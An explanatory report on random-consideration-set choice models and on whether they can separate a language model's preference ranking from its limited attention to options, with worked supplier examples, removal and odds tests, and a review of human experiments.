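# Recovering Language Model Preferences with Random-Consideration-Set Models

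## Menus, defaults and how a language model's answer is sampled

A random-consideration-set model is an economic model of choice in which the chooser notices only some of the options each time, partly by chance, and takes the best of those. Economists developed these models with shoppers and voters in mind. They proved that, under stated conditions, an observer who sees only how often each option is chosen across many sets of options can infer both the chooser's ranking and how likely each option is to be noticed. Language models also give varying answers to the same question, and people now let them make real choices, which raises the question of whether the inference carries over to them. No published study appears to have tested this, so for now the answer has to come from proofs about human choice and from language model experiments that had other aims.

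Suppose a company asks an AI assistant to choose supplier a, b or c, or keep the current one, and sends the same request 1,000 times. Suppose also that the assistant picks b 560 times, a 300 times and c 70 times, and keeps the current supplier 70 times. That is enough answers to estimate b's share to within about three percentage points. Does the assistant prefer b?

The option an assistant picks most often may not be the one it ranks highest. Suppose it ranks option a first, b second and c third, but notices a only 30% of the time, b 80% and c 50%, each independently of the others, and keeps the current supplier when it notices none of them. It then picks a in 30% of its answers. It picks b when it notices b and misses a, which happens 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time. It picks c 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 7% of the time and keeps the current supplier in the remaining 7%. An assistant that ranks b first,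 a second and c third, and notices b 56% of the time, a 68% and c 50%, would produce the same four shares to the nearest percent. Both examples use the model that Manzini and Mariotti (2012) proposed for human choosers in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, in which an option can win often because of the attention it gets as well as because of its rank.

### The vocabulary of choice

A menu is the set of options offered in one choice problem, not counting the default, so the menu above is {a, b, c}. The default is the outcome that holds unless the chooser picks something else. The choice probability of b is the long-run share of sampled answers that pick b from a given menu; 560 out of 1,000 is an estimate of it. The consideration set contains the options the chooser compares on a given occasion. In Manzini and Mariotti's examples, a computer buyer has not heard of the latest models,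 a hurried doctor overlooks the relevant disease, and a voter ignores some candidates on purpose. The attention probability of an option, written γ, is the chance that it enters the consideration set.

Saying that the assistant failed to notice a can only mean that a was not part of the comparison on that occasion, because the prompt includes all three suppliers and the network processes every word of it. This sense of attention is unrelated to the "attention mechanism" inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

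A preference order ranks the options from best to worst, without ties or cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use "preference" to mean that a model's behaviour can be explained as if such an order had generated it, without making any claim about the mechanism. This report uses the word in the same way, and does not imply that the model experiences anything.

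Limited attention is only one way to explain why choices vary. Economists more often reach for a random utility model, in which the chooser draws a complete preference order at random on each occasion and takes the option at the top. In the supplier case, 56% of the draws might put b on top and 30% might put a there. (Chawla and colleagues give the name to a narrower class, in which each option has one fixed score plus independent noise. The wider sense is the usual one in economics.)

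The Luce rule is a simple special case. Each option has a fixed weight, and the chooser picks it with probability proportional to that weight. With weights of 56 for b, 30 for a, and 7 each for c and the current supplier, the rule reproduces the shares above. Without c, b's share becomes 56/93, about 60%, and a's becomes 30/93, about 32%. The odds between b and a are still 56 to 30, because under the Luce rule the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

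Economists have long doubted that the property holds in general. In the standard counterexample, a commuter takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time. The city then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. The Luce rule gives all three options equal weight, so the train's share falls from a half to a third, though one would expect the train to keep its half and the buses to split the rest. A random utility model can produce the expected shares if the train ranks first in half of the preference orders and one of the buses ranks first in the other half.

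The first supplier story also breaks the property, and more strongly. With b on the menu, the assistant picks a more than four times as often as c (30% against 7%). Without b, a stays at 30% while c rises to 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% and overtakes it. Manzini and Mariotti call this a choice frequency reversal. It happens because b gets a lot of attention and ranks below a but above c, so its presence takes choices away from c and none from a.

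Regularity is the weaker requirement that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing any other option. The company's choices would violate it if adding a badly overpriced fourth supplier raised b's share from 56% to 65%. Every random utility model satisfies regularity, because in any fixed preference order a new option can displace the top option but cannot move another existing option to the top. Manzini and Mariotti's model is a special case of random utility, so it satisfies regularity even where it violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

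### How a model produces one answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. In the notation of Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the probability of token i is

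$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

where $u_i$ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature. Suppose the labels A and B have logits of 2 and 1, and every other token has a negligible score. At temperature 1 the odds are e to 1, so the model writes A about 73% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the gap between the logits counts double and the share rises to 88%. At temperature 2 it falls to 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token wins every time.

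When the answer is one token long, this is a Luce rule with weights $\exp(u_i/\tau)$. Changing the menu changes the prompt, which may change every logit, so the independence of irrelevant alternatives need not hold across menus.

Many systems also apply top-p truncation. The software keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If the supplier choice came down to one token with the shares above, a threshold of 0.85 would keep b and a, which together have 86%, and discard the other two. The assistant would then never pick c or keep the current supplier. Someone who saw only the assistant's choices could not tell an option discarded this way from one that is never noticed.

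Experimenters often cannot set these controls. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature and top-p as unsupported from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 onward, and ignores them if a user sends them. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message showing that only the default temperature of 1 is allowed. But GPT-5.2 accepts both settings when the user turns its reasoning off, according to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, another thread there.

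Most answers are longer than one token, and the words before the choice also vary. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, ran an experiment close to the supplier case. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, at temperature 1, to buy Pampers diapers, Huggies diapers or neither. Huggies cost 30 cents apiece and Pampers 25 to 40 cents, with 1,000 runs at each of the 16 Pampers prices. In each run they found the first token that settles the choice, which they call the pivot token, and recorded the probabilities at that point. It was about the sixth token on average, after openings such as "I would choose". They prove that the average of these probabilities over many runs converges to the choice probabilities when sampling at temperature 1 without truncation.

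Their figures can also be used to estimate roughly how much of the randomness came from each stage of sampling. At a given price, the variance across runs averaged 0.111 for the choice of Pampers and 0.0046 for the probability of Pampers at the pivot token. By the law of total variance, the opening words account for only about 4% of the variation in choice, and the draw of the brand token accounts for the rest.

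That split comes from a prompt that drew short lead-ins. A reasoning model may write pages before it answers, and that text probably determines the answer, so most of the randomness would come from sampling the reasoning, not the final token. If the reasoning compares a with c and never mentions b, that alone is weak evidence that b was outside the model's consideration set, because written reasoning can be an incomplete record of what determined the answer.

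### One prompt or many

So far the prompt has stayed fixed, and the variation has come from repeated sampling. Sun and Zhang point out that some of it can also come from the provider's systems, such as the routing of requests. A different kind of variation appears when the experimenter changes the wording, the order of the options or their labels but keeps the options the same.

The effect of a product's position can be very large. In the shopping experiments in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), being listed first raised a product's chances of being chosen by 90 percentage points with GPT-4.1 Nano and lowered them by 35 points with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both are small models that their makers have since replaced, but position effects are common. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) also found that a product's position on the page can significantly affect whether an AI shopper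 selects it. In the same experiments, some brands of stapler never sold, and sales figures alone do not show whether every other stapler was better or the agents did not consider those brands.

A choice probability is therefore defined for a particular prompt, and the same menu can be presented in many prompts. If the assistant picks b 90% of the time when b comes first and 10% of the time in either other position, the average over positions is 37%, which doesn't match its behaviour in any position. Chawla and colleagues show each pair of items in both orders and in four wordings, with random labels, and sample each combination repeatedly, so they can analyse the answers either pooled or within one fixed condition.

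### Three kinds of default

"Default" can refer to quite different things, and what one may infer from it depends on which is meant.

The simplest default is to choose nothing. Manzini and Mariotti's examples are walking away from the shop, abstaining from a vote, and running out of time over a chess move. "Neither" in the diaper experiment is a default of this kind, and a language model's refusal more or less is too. Chawla and colleagues report that language models frequently refuse to choose between two alternatives, especially in hard ethical cases, and sometimes state that they are picking at random. But a refusal may have little to do with the options, because if it stems from safety training, it could occur however good they were.

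A pre-selected option works differently. Suppose the order form arrives with b already ticked. The default is now one of the three suppliers, visible on the form, and the assistant selects it by leaving the form unchanged. A default that is one of the options is called a status quo, or reference option, and any of the options can be the default.

The current supplier in the opening case has a price and a record, and leaving it may cost money. An assistant that keeps it may have compared it with a, b and c and found it better. Both stories at the start assumed that the assistant kept the current supplier only when it had noticed nothing else. That assumption is natural when someone walks out of a shop without buying anything, but it is a strong one when there is an existing contract.

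Many experiments on language models remove the default and use forced choice, where the prompt allows only the listed options. Chawla and colleagues do this, as do Buchanan and Foster, who ask for a single token such as A or B. Some probability still goes to tokens outside the menu. Buchanan and Foster measure the share that stays on the menu and note that it cannot reach exactly 100% at any positive temperature unless the other tokens are blocked.

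### Why attention needs a restriction

If attention were unrestricted, so that any consideration set could have any probability and these probabilities could change from menu to menu, the 1,000 answers would be consistent with every possible ranking of the suppliers. Even a million answers would not rule out any ranking.

Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026), in *Revealed Attentional Interference*, give the argument in a remark and a footnote. Write ρ(x|S) for the probability that the chooser picks x from menu S, and μ(T|S) for the probability that the consideration set is T. Now assume that the chooser only ever considers one option at a time, and set

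$$\mu(\{x\}\,|\,S) = \rho(x\,|\,S)$$

for every option and every menu. Since no option ever meets a rival, the ranking never comes into play, and the choice probabilities match the data exactly whatever the ranking is. In the supplier case, the assistant would consider b alone 56% of the time, a alone 30%, c alone 7%, and nothing the remaining 7%. The order c, a, b then fits as well as b, a, c. Further menus do not help, because one can repeat the construction for each of them.

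*A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2019) made the same point earlier. Manzini and Mariotti prove a related result, that their own model can fit any pattern of choices if the attention probabilities may vary freely with the menu.

Anyone who wants to infer a preference order from choice frequencies has to assume some restriction on attention and defend it. For example, one could assume that an assistant with three suppliers in its prompt compares at least two of them. This may be true, but it is a belief about how the assistant works, and that belief doesn't come from the choice frequencies.

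Four accounts explain the randomness in different ways. The first assumes a specific attention rule, either Manzini and Mariotti's independent-attention rule or Brady and Rehbeck's set-weight rule, and uses the default to separate attention from preference. Cattaneo and colleagues assume only that a consideration set never becomes less likely when an option outside it is removed from the menu. The other two accounts have no attention stage, so they in effect assume that the model compares everything on the menu every time. Buchanan and Foster treat the logits as the model's utilities and the randomness as noise that the sampling step adds at a scale set by the temperature. Chawla and colleagues assume that the model has several preference orders and uses one of them for each answer.

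## The case that a default option separates preference from attention

On the full menu, the assistant that ranks supplier a first and the assistant that ranks b first choose with the same frequencies. Their choices differ once the company takes a off the list. The assistant that ranks a first now picks b 80% of the time instead of 56%, because it no longer chooses a over b when it would have noticed both. The assistant that ranks b first still picks b 56% of the time, because it already chose b whenever it noticed b. Changing the menu can therefore show which supplier an assistant ranks first, which no number of answers from a single menu could do.

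Manzini and Mariotti build a general method on this observation. Write p(a, A) for the probability of choosing a from menu A, and b ≻ a for "b ranks above a". The independent-attention rule is then

$$p(a,A)=\gamma(a)\prod_{b\in A,\; b\succ a}\bigl(1-\gamma(b)\bigr)$$

The chooser picks option a only if it notices a and misses every option it ranks higher, so options ranked below a don't affect how often a is chosen. It gets the default, d, when it notices nothing. The probability of this is the product of 1 − γ over every option on the menu, where γ is the probability of noticing that option and must lie strictly between 0 and 1.

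With a ≻ b ≻ c and attention probabilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the rule gives these choice probabilities:

| Menu | a | b | c | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| {a, b} | 0.30 | 0.56 | – | 0.14 |
| {a, c} | 0.30 | – | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| {b, c} | – | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| {a} | 0.30 | – | – | 0.70 |
| {b} | – | 0.80 | – | 0.20 |
| {c} | – | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |

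A company that ranked the suppliers by pairwise wins would get the assistant's preferences badly wrong. Supplier b beats a by 56 to 30 and c by 80 to 10, and c beats a by 35 to 30, so the company would rank a last even though the assistant ranks it first.

Pairwise wins can even form a cycle. Manzini and Mariotti give an example with the same ranking and attention probabilities of 4/9, 1/2 and 9/10. In it, a beats b by 44% to 28%, b beats c by 50% to 45%, and c beats a by 50% to 44%, although the ranking behind the choices has no cycle. The pairwise frequencies are transitive if better options get at least as much attention as worse ones.

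### The removal test

The removal test ranks options by whether removing one changes how often another is chosen, not by which is chosen most often. Removing b from the full menu leaves a at 30%, while removing a raises b from 56% to 80%, so a ranks above b. Removing c leaves b at 56%, while removing b raises c from 7% to 35%, so b ranks above c. Removing c also leaves a at 30%, while removing a raises c from 7% to 10%, so a ranks above c.

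The test works because removing an option affects the choice shares only of options ranked below it. If b ranked above a, the assistant would sometimes notice both and pick b. With b removed, it would pick something else on those occasions, sometimes a, and a's share would rise. If a's share stays the same, there are no such occasions, so b does not rank above a. Ordinary revealed preference applies the same logic to a chooser who never varies, since removing a rejected option should not change that chooser's pick.

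The size of the effect measures attention to the removed option. When a leaves the full menu, b's share rises from 0.56 to 0.80, c's from 0.07 to 0.10 and the default's from 0.07 to 0.10. All three grow by the same factor, about 1.43, which is 1/(1 − 0.3). In general, removing an option with attention γ multiplies the share of every lower-ranked option, and of the default, by 1/(1 − γ).

Manzini and Mariotti's 2012 working paper uses five conditions to characterise the rule. The published version needs only two, i-Asymmetry and i-Independence, as Manzini and Mariotti (2014) show in *Supplement to "Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets"*. Under i-Asymmetry, if removing b changes a's probability, then removing a must leave b's probability unchanged. Under i-Independence, removing b must change the probability of a, or of the default, by the same factor in every menu. Manzini and Mariotti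 prove that the rule is the only random choice rule with both properties, and that the choice probabilities uniquely determine the ranking and every γ. The theorem assumes that the observer has data from every possible menu, and that every option on a menu is chosen with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

"Uniquely" here means that if the rule is true, no second ranking fits. The removal test can still give a clean result when the rule is false, as in this example, which adds numbers to one of the supplement's counterexamples. Suppose the menu {a, b} gives a 30%, b 50% and the default 20%. Alone on the menu, a gets 30% and b gets 60%. Removing b leaves a unchanged and removing a raises b, so the test puts a above b. But with attention probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, b should get only 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% when a is present. The default's share also exposes the failure. Removing a doubles that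 share when b is also on the menu (from 20% to 40%) but multiplies it by 1.43 when a was the only option (from 70% to 100%), which contradicts i-Independence.

There is a way to find attention probabilities without knowing the ranking and without offering any option on its own. It uses only the default's share in three two-option menus:

$$\gamma(a)=1-\sqrt{\frac{p(d,\{a,b\})\;p(d,\{a,c\})}{p(d,\{b,c\})}}$$

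Each default share is the product of two options' chances of being missed. The numerator therefore contains (1 − γ(a)) twice and the terms for b and c once each. Dividing by the denominator cancels the b and c terms, leaving (1 − γ(a))². In the supplier example, γ(a) = 1 − √(0.14 × 0.35/0.10) = 1 − √0.49 = 0.3. The same calculation gives 0.8 for b and 0.5 for c.

Sampling error affects some parts of the method more than others. With 1,000 answers per menu, b's rise of 24 points is about twelve times its standard error. The rise of c from 7% to 10% is only about two and a half times its standard error, so the order of a and c is much less certain. No sample can show that a's share is exactly unchanged, and 1,000 answers from each menu estimate the change only to within about four points either way. The formula for γ(a) gives a noisier estimate still, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.21 to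 0.39. Offering a alone would narrow that interval to 0.27 to 0.33 with a third as many answers. It would make sense to do both, since a clear disagreement between the two estimates would be evidence that attention to a depends on what else is on the menu.

This gets harder as the model chooses the default less often. If an assistant keeps the current supplier in 1% of its answers, 1,000 answers contain about ten such cases, and the formula uses ratios of such small counts. If the assistant never keeps the current supplier, the formula cannot be used. This could easily happen with a language model that strongly tends to complete its task, or one whose sampling settings exclude unlikely answers.

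### When options draw attention together

It is a strong assumption that an assistant notices each option independently. It might bring up b mainly because b and c are an obvious comparison, such as two cheap suppliers in the same region. *Menu-Dependent Stochastic Feasibility* (Brady and Rehbeck, 2016) allows for such links. Its model was primarily about availability, where a shop may be out of some items and those items may tend to run out together, but the same mathematics can describe attention.

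Their set-weight rule gives each possible consideration set D a positive weight w(D), including the empty set. When the menu is A, the probability that the chooser considers exactly the set D is

$$\mu(D\,|\,A)=\frac{w(D)}{\sum_{C\subseteq A}w(C)}$$

The chooser then picks the best option in D, or the default if D is empty. When an option leaves the menu, the sets that contain it can no longer be drawn, and the remaining sets keep their relative probabilities.

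The chooser could also form a set first and then cross off whatever is not on offer, so that {b, c} becomes {b} when c is missing, instead of dropping out. In *Supplement to "Menu-Dependent Stochastic Feasibility"* (2016), Brady and Rehbeck argue against this version, partly because it makes the weights hard to recover and partly because the chooser considers a set of options before looking at the menu. Their own procedure, in which the chooser sees the menu first, seems to be a better fit for an assistant that reads a list of suppliers before it writes anything, though a model with learned associations to certain brands might behave more like the crossing-off procedure. Ryan (2024) proves that choices fit Manzini and Mariotti's rule, which assumes independent attention, exactly when they fit both Brady and Rehbeck's rule and a generalised form of the crossing-off procedure.

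Brady and Rehbeck have an example, which Horan (2018) reprints in *Random Consideration and Choice*, where the removal test fails. In percentages, the shares are:

| Menu | a | b | c | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 35 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| {a, b} | 33.3 | 50 | – | 16.7 |
| {a, c} | 50 | – | 25 | 25 |
| {b, c} | – | 84.6 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| {a} | 50 | – | – | 50 |
| {b} | – | 75 | – | 25 |
| {c} | – | – | 50 | 50 |

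Removing a from the full menu raises b's choice probability from 55% to about 85%, and removing b raises a's from 35% to 50%. Each option appears to reduce how often the other is chosen, which cannot happen under independent attention, so the removal test gives no ranking.

The odds test does. Divide an option's share by the default's share in the same menu. Under the set-weight rule the two shares have the same denominator, so it cancels:

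$$\frac{p(x,A)}{p(d,A)}=\frac{\text{total weight of the sets in } A \text{ whose best option is } x}{w(\varnothing)}$$

If a ranks above b, adding b to a menu that already has a raises a's odds relative to the default. The new consideration sets all contain b, but a is still the best option in some of them, such as {a, b}. Adding a to a menu that already has b doesn't change b's odds, because every new set contains a and b is never the best option in any of them.

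In Brady and Rehbeck's example, adding b to {a, c} raises a's odds relative to the default from 2:1 to 7:1, while adding a to {b, c} leaves b's odds at 11:1, so a ranks above b. Adding c to {a, b} raises b's odds from 3:1 to 11:1, while c's odds are 1:1 in every menu, so b ranks above c. Adding a worse option can improve a's odds because it makes an empty consideration set less likely, and the default's share falls proportionally more than a's does.

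The odds test also gives the correct result in the supplier example, where a's odds against the default rise from 0.86 to 4.3 when b joins {a, c}, while b's odds are 8 with or without a. This agreement is expected because independent attention is the special case of the set-weight rule in which w(D) is the product of γ for each option in D and 1 − γ for each other option.

The default also reveals the weights. Scale them so that they sum to 1 over the subsets of the full menu X. The default's share in X is then simply w(∅), and in a smaller menu B it is w(∅) divided by the total weight of the sets inside B. The ratio p(d, X)/p(d, B) is therefore that total weight. To isolate the weight of a single set D, one starts from the total for D, subtracts the totals for its smaller subsets, and adds back whatever has been subtracted twice. This is the method of inclusion and exclusion:

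$$w(D)=\sum_{B\subseteq D}(-1)^{|D|-|B|}\,\frac{p(d,X)}{p(d,B)}$$

Here |D| is the number of options in D, and the default's share of the empty menu counts as 1. For the set {b, c} in Brady and Rehbeck's example, the totals are 0.65 for {b, c}, 0.20 for {b}, 0.10 for {c} and 0.05 for the empty set. The weight is 0.65 − 0.20 − 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.40, the largest of the eight, so the chooser often considers b and c together without a. In the supplier example, the same calculation gives {b, c} a weight of 0.28, which equals 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5, as it should if the chooser notices each option independently.

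Three options have eight possible consideration sets, and since the weights on those sets sum to 1, seven weights are free. In general, n options require 2ⁿ − 1 weights, compared with n attention probabilities under the independent-attention rule. For ten suppliers, that is 1,023 weights compared with 10 probabilities. There are also 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty menus, each with one default share, so the default shares are exactly enough to determine the weights. They can refute the rule with free weights only if they imply a negative weight, so any other evidence on whether a single ranking fits has to come from the shares of the named options.

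At 1,000 answers per menu, ten suppliers would require about a million answers, which is expensive to collect from a language model and impossible to collect from a person. Brady and Rehbeck also characterise a smaller version in which the chooser never considers more than two options at a time. It has n weights for single options and n(n − 1)/2 for pairs, so 55 for ten suppliers. This version is easier to estimate, but it assumes that the assistant never considers more than two bids at once.

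### Attraction without overload

Because attention is correlated under the set-weight rule, adding an option can raise the probability of choosing an existing one. Economists call this an attraction effect, and it cannot happen under Manzini and Mariotti's rule. In Brady and Rehbeck's example, adding c to {a, b} raises the probability of choosing a from 33.3% to 35% and of choosing b from 50% to 55%. This violates regularity, so no random utility model can reproduce it.

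Choice overload is a different anomaly, in which a longer menu makes people more likely to stay with the default. Neither rule allows it. Under independent attention, each extra option multiplies the default's share by 1 − γ, which is less than 1. Under the set-weight rule, a larger menu adds positive weights to the denominator and leaves w(∅) unchanged, so the default's share also falls. Brady and Rehbeck note this, and find it reasonable when the model describes which items are in stock, since a larger range makes it more likely that something is available. Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, reach the same conclusion about the default's share for every model of limited consideration that they examine.

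This is an easy check to run before trying to recover a ranking. If an assistant keeps the current supplier 7% of the time when it has three bids and 20% of the time when it has four, neither rule describes that assistant. It might be comparing the bids, finding them hard to tell apart, and keeping the current supplier for that reason. That would be a sensible way to use a default, and it wouldn't involve overlooking any bids.

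### What forced choice takes away

Most preference experiments on language models give no default. Manzini and Mariotti consider a version of their rule for that case, in which a chooser who notices nothing simply tries again until something turns up. The choice probabilities become

$$p(a,A)=\frac{\gamma(a)\prod_{b\in A,\;b\succ a}(1-\gamma(b))}{1-\prod_{b\in A}(1-\gamma(b))}$$

With two options, a forced choice makes it impossible to separate preference from attention. In the supplier example, a forced choice between a and b would give a about 35% and b about 65%. An assistant that ranks a first and notices a 30% of the time and b 80% of the time produces those shares. So does an assistant that ranks b first and notices a 30% of the time and b 36% of the time. Manzini and Mariotti show that either order fits any such pair of shares, each with a continuum of attention probabilities. The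 data provide only one number, a's share, which is not enough to determine two attention probabilities and a ranking.

Manzini and Mariotti left open which conditions characterise this version of the rule. Horan supplies them and also shows that larger menus make the inference possible again, since menus of two and three options are enough to recover both the ranking and every attention probability. Horan looks at how adding a third option changes the odds between the other two. The odds stay the same if the third option ranks above both or below both. If it ranks between them, both their shares fall, but the worse option's share falls by a larger factor, so the odds move towards the better one.

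Without b on the menu, the odds of a over c are 30 to 35, or about 0.86. With b, they are 30 to 7, or about 4.3. Adding c does not change the odds between a and b, and adding a does not change the odds between b and c. So b ranks between a and c, and because adding b raises the odds of a over c, the ranking must be a, b, c. The ratio of the two odds of a over c, 0.86/4.3 = 0.2, is the probability that b is not considered, so γ(b) = 0.8. The two-option menus then give γ(a) and γ(c). The odds of b over a are 1.87, so γ(a) = 0.8/(1.87 + 0.8) = 0.3. The odds of b over c are 8, so γ(c) = 0.8/(8 × 0.2) = 0.5.

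One can then multiply the chances of missing each supplier to get 7%, the default's share in the full menu, without having observed a default choice. Horan rightly finds this surprising. It suggests that under independent attention, a default is convenient but an experimenter with three or more options could do without one.

I would not rely on that for language models, for reasons Horan's own analysis gives. Many different patterns of default choice lead to the same shares once the default is removed, and only one of them is consistent with independent attention, so forced-choice data cannot test the predicted 7%. Horan also stresses that independent attention is unusual in how little information is lost with the default. In a Luce rule where the default has its own weight, the remaining shares contain no information about that weight. In Brady and Rehbeck's example, the attraction effect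 disappears when the default is left out. Adding c to a and b then lowers a's share of the remaining choices from 40% to 37% and b's from 60% to 58%. Horan gives a mixture of preference orders that reproduces all of these reduced shares, so an observer who had only those shares would have no reason to suspect limited attention.

Horan's problem also differs from a forced-choice prompt. Horan considers a shop that records sales but not the customers who leave without buying. Those customers had a default option, even though the shop didn't record them. The prompt "answer A, B or C" removes the default, and we don't know what a model does instead. It might keep comparing until some option stands out, as the formula requires, or it might fall back on the first option in the list. In the second case, the fallback would add choices unrelated to rank, and the odds calculation would count them as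 evidence of rank.

### Which rule fits people

Aguiar and colleagues tested these rules in an online experiment. They recruited 2,135 participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and collected 12,297 choices. The options were five lotteries with prizes of up to 50 tokens. The default was a guaranteed payment of 12 tokens, which always came first on the screen and was already selected. Across the sample, participants saw all 31 possible combinations of the lotteries as menus.

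The experiment also varied how hard it was to inspect an option. In the hardest condition, participants had to do five two-digit additions and subtractions to learn each prize. The middle condition required three, and the easiest showed the prize directly. The default never required any arithmetic. Each person chose from one or two menus and faced each menu at all three levels of difficulty.

Because people's tastes surely differ, Aguiar and colleagues let the ranking vary from person to person and assumed that attention did not depend on it. They first estimated the consideration probabilities from the default's shares alone, using the inclusion-and-exclusion formula in the case of the set-weight rule. They then removed the estimated effect of attention from the other shares and tested whether the adjusted shares could come from a population that considers every option. The supplier example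 illustrates the second step. In the menu {a, b}, the assistant considers a alone 6% of the time and both options 24% of the time. It picks a 30% of the time, so it must pick a in (30 − 6)/24 = 100% of the cases where it considers both. A figure between 0 and 100% would mean that the ranking varies.

Each p-value below is the probability of a misfit at least as large as the observed one if the model were true, so a small value is evidence against the model. In the two limited-attention columns, participants are also assumed to maximise expected utility, meaning that they value a lottery by the average utility of its prizes.

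| Difficulty | Random utility | Independent attention | Set-weight rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Medium | 0.09 | – | 0.48 |
| High | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| All choices pooled | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.26 |

Only the set-weight rule is never rejected, either in the pooled data or at any difficulty level. Aguiar and colleagues reject random utility in the pooled data and, at the 10% level, at medium difficulty. They also count independent attention as rejected at medium difficulty, because it is a special case of random utility. Independent attention fits the hardest condition, perhaps because people under pressure fall back on simpler habits. They find signs of an attraction effect only at medium difficulty, and no statistical support for choice overload. The published version, *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2023), keeps the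 main result that random utility cannot explain the population's behaviour, while the set-weight rule is not rejected.

I find the comparison across the three conditions more persuasive than any single p-value. The lotteries were the same at every level of difficulty, so the distribution of preferences should be too. Aguiar and colleagues rejected a single stable distribution under random utility (p < 0.002) but could not reject one under the set-weight rule (p = 0.66), which attributes all of the change between conditions to attention. They estimate that participants facing all five lotteries considered the whole menu 21% of the time in the hardest condition, 62% in the middle one and 91% in the easiest. The share of people who missed the lottery they would have liked best fell from 24% to 17% to 4%.

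The set-weight rule had 31 free weights, and failing to reject such a flexible model is weaker support than failing to reject one with five parameters. The pooled test partly addresses this because it uses three times as many choices as any single condition.

Aguiar and colleagues treat the default, a sure 12 tokens, as worse than every lottery, so they infer that anyone who kept it considered nothing else. This ranking holds for people with a moderate dislike of risk. But by their own calculations, someone with a strong dislike of risk would prefer the sure payment to four of the five lotteries. About half of their participants fall into a range of risk attitudes that includes such people. A strongly risk-averse participant could have worked out every prize, chosen the 12 tokens on purpose, and been counted in the estimates as not paying attention.

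Testing a language model would avoid some of the experiment's difficulties. Each participant saw at most two menus, so Aguiar and colleagues had to test the rules on a population of people with different tastes. A single model can answer from all 31 menus 1,000 times each, which would provide the repeated choices that Manzini and Mariotti's theorem describes. Existing data don't allow the removal and odds tests, because these need answers from menus with one brand missing, and Sun and Zhang's diaper experiment included both brands every time.

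## The case for weaker assumptions about attention

The independent-attention and set-weight rules recover a ranking because each commits to a formula for attention, and the wrong formula can put the best option last. Cattaneo and colleagues show this with an online shopper who ranks product c first, a second and b third. She makes 85% of her searches on an engine that lists b before a and a before c. Her laptop shows all three products (20% of searches), her tablet only the first two (50%) and her phone only the first (15%). The other 15% of searches go to a second engine, where she opens a single link. If a is available, that link describes a and c, and otherwise it describes b. Her choices, in percentages, are:

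| Menu | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| {a, b} | 85 | 15 | – |
| {a, c} | 15 | – | 85 |
| {b, c} | – | 30 | 70 |

A version of the set-weight rule with no default and one weight set to zero fits these figures exactly. It ranks the products a, b, c, which puts her favourite last.

There are two ways to infer preferences without such a formula. One is to assume only that attention changes in a certain direction when the menu shrinks. The other is to assume that the chooser always considers the default, without assuming anything about how attention changes.

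### Monotonic attention

Cattaneo and colleagues' random attention model has one ranking and one restriction on attention. Removing an option never makes a consideration set less likely if the set did not contain that option:

$$\mu(D\,|\,A)\;\le\;\mu(D\,|\,A\setminus\{b\})\quad\text{whenever } b\notin D$$

They call this monotonic attention. The idea is that removing b rules out some consideration sets, which leaves more probability for the others. The shopper satisfies it, because a tablet that shows b and a still shows b and a after c sells out. So does someone who reads only the first page of search results, or who picks a feature at random and ignores every product without it. Both rules from the previous section satisfy it too. The assistant that ranks supplier a first considers exactly b and c 28% of the time when a is on the menu and 40% when it is not.

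Suppose that removing b from menu A lowers a's choice probability. Under monotonic attention, a must then rank above b. To see why, divide the occasions on which the chooser picks a from A into those where the consideration set contains b and those where it doesn't. The sets without b remain possible after b has gone, a is still the best option in each of them, and each is at least as likely as before. These sets therefore contribute at least as much to a's share as they did before, and any fall must come from the sets that contained b:

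$$p(a,A)-p(a,A\setminus\{b\})\;\le\;\sum_{\substack{D\subseteq A,\; b\in D\\ a\text{ best in }D}}\mu(D\,|\,A)$$

If the left side is positive, the chooser sometimes considers a and b together and picks a.

The size of the fall is a lower bound on how often this happens. Removing b from the shopper's full menu cuts a's share from 50% to 15%, so she must pick a over b in a direct comparison at least 35% of the time. The true figure is 50%, all of it on the tablet. No other removal lowers any share, so this method correctly ranks a above b but leaves c unplaced. It also needs no default, so it can be used on forced-choice data.

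A fall of this kind violates regularity. If the data obey regularity, we can't infer anything about the ranking from monotonic attention alone, because the data can then be explained by a chooser who only ever considers one option at a time. This explanation satisfies monotonic attention and fits every ranking.

The weaker assumption greatly limits what choice data can reveal about preferences. Independent attention always produces regular data, so the assistant that ranks supplier a first never shows the kind of fall that the method needs. The removal test recovers this assistant's whole ranking from seven menus, but under monotonic attention alone, the same menus leave all six rankings possible. In Brady and Rehbeck's example, where adding c raises the shares of both a and b, the method places c last but cannot order a and b.

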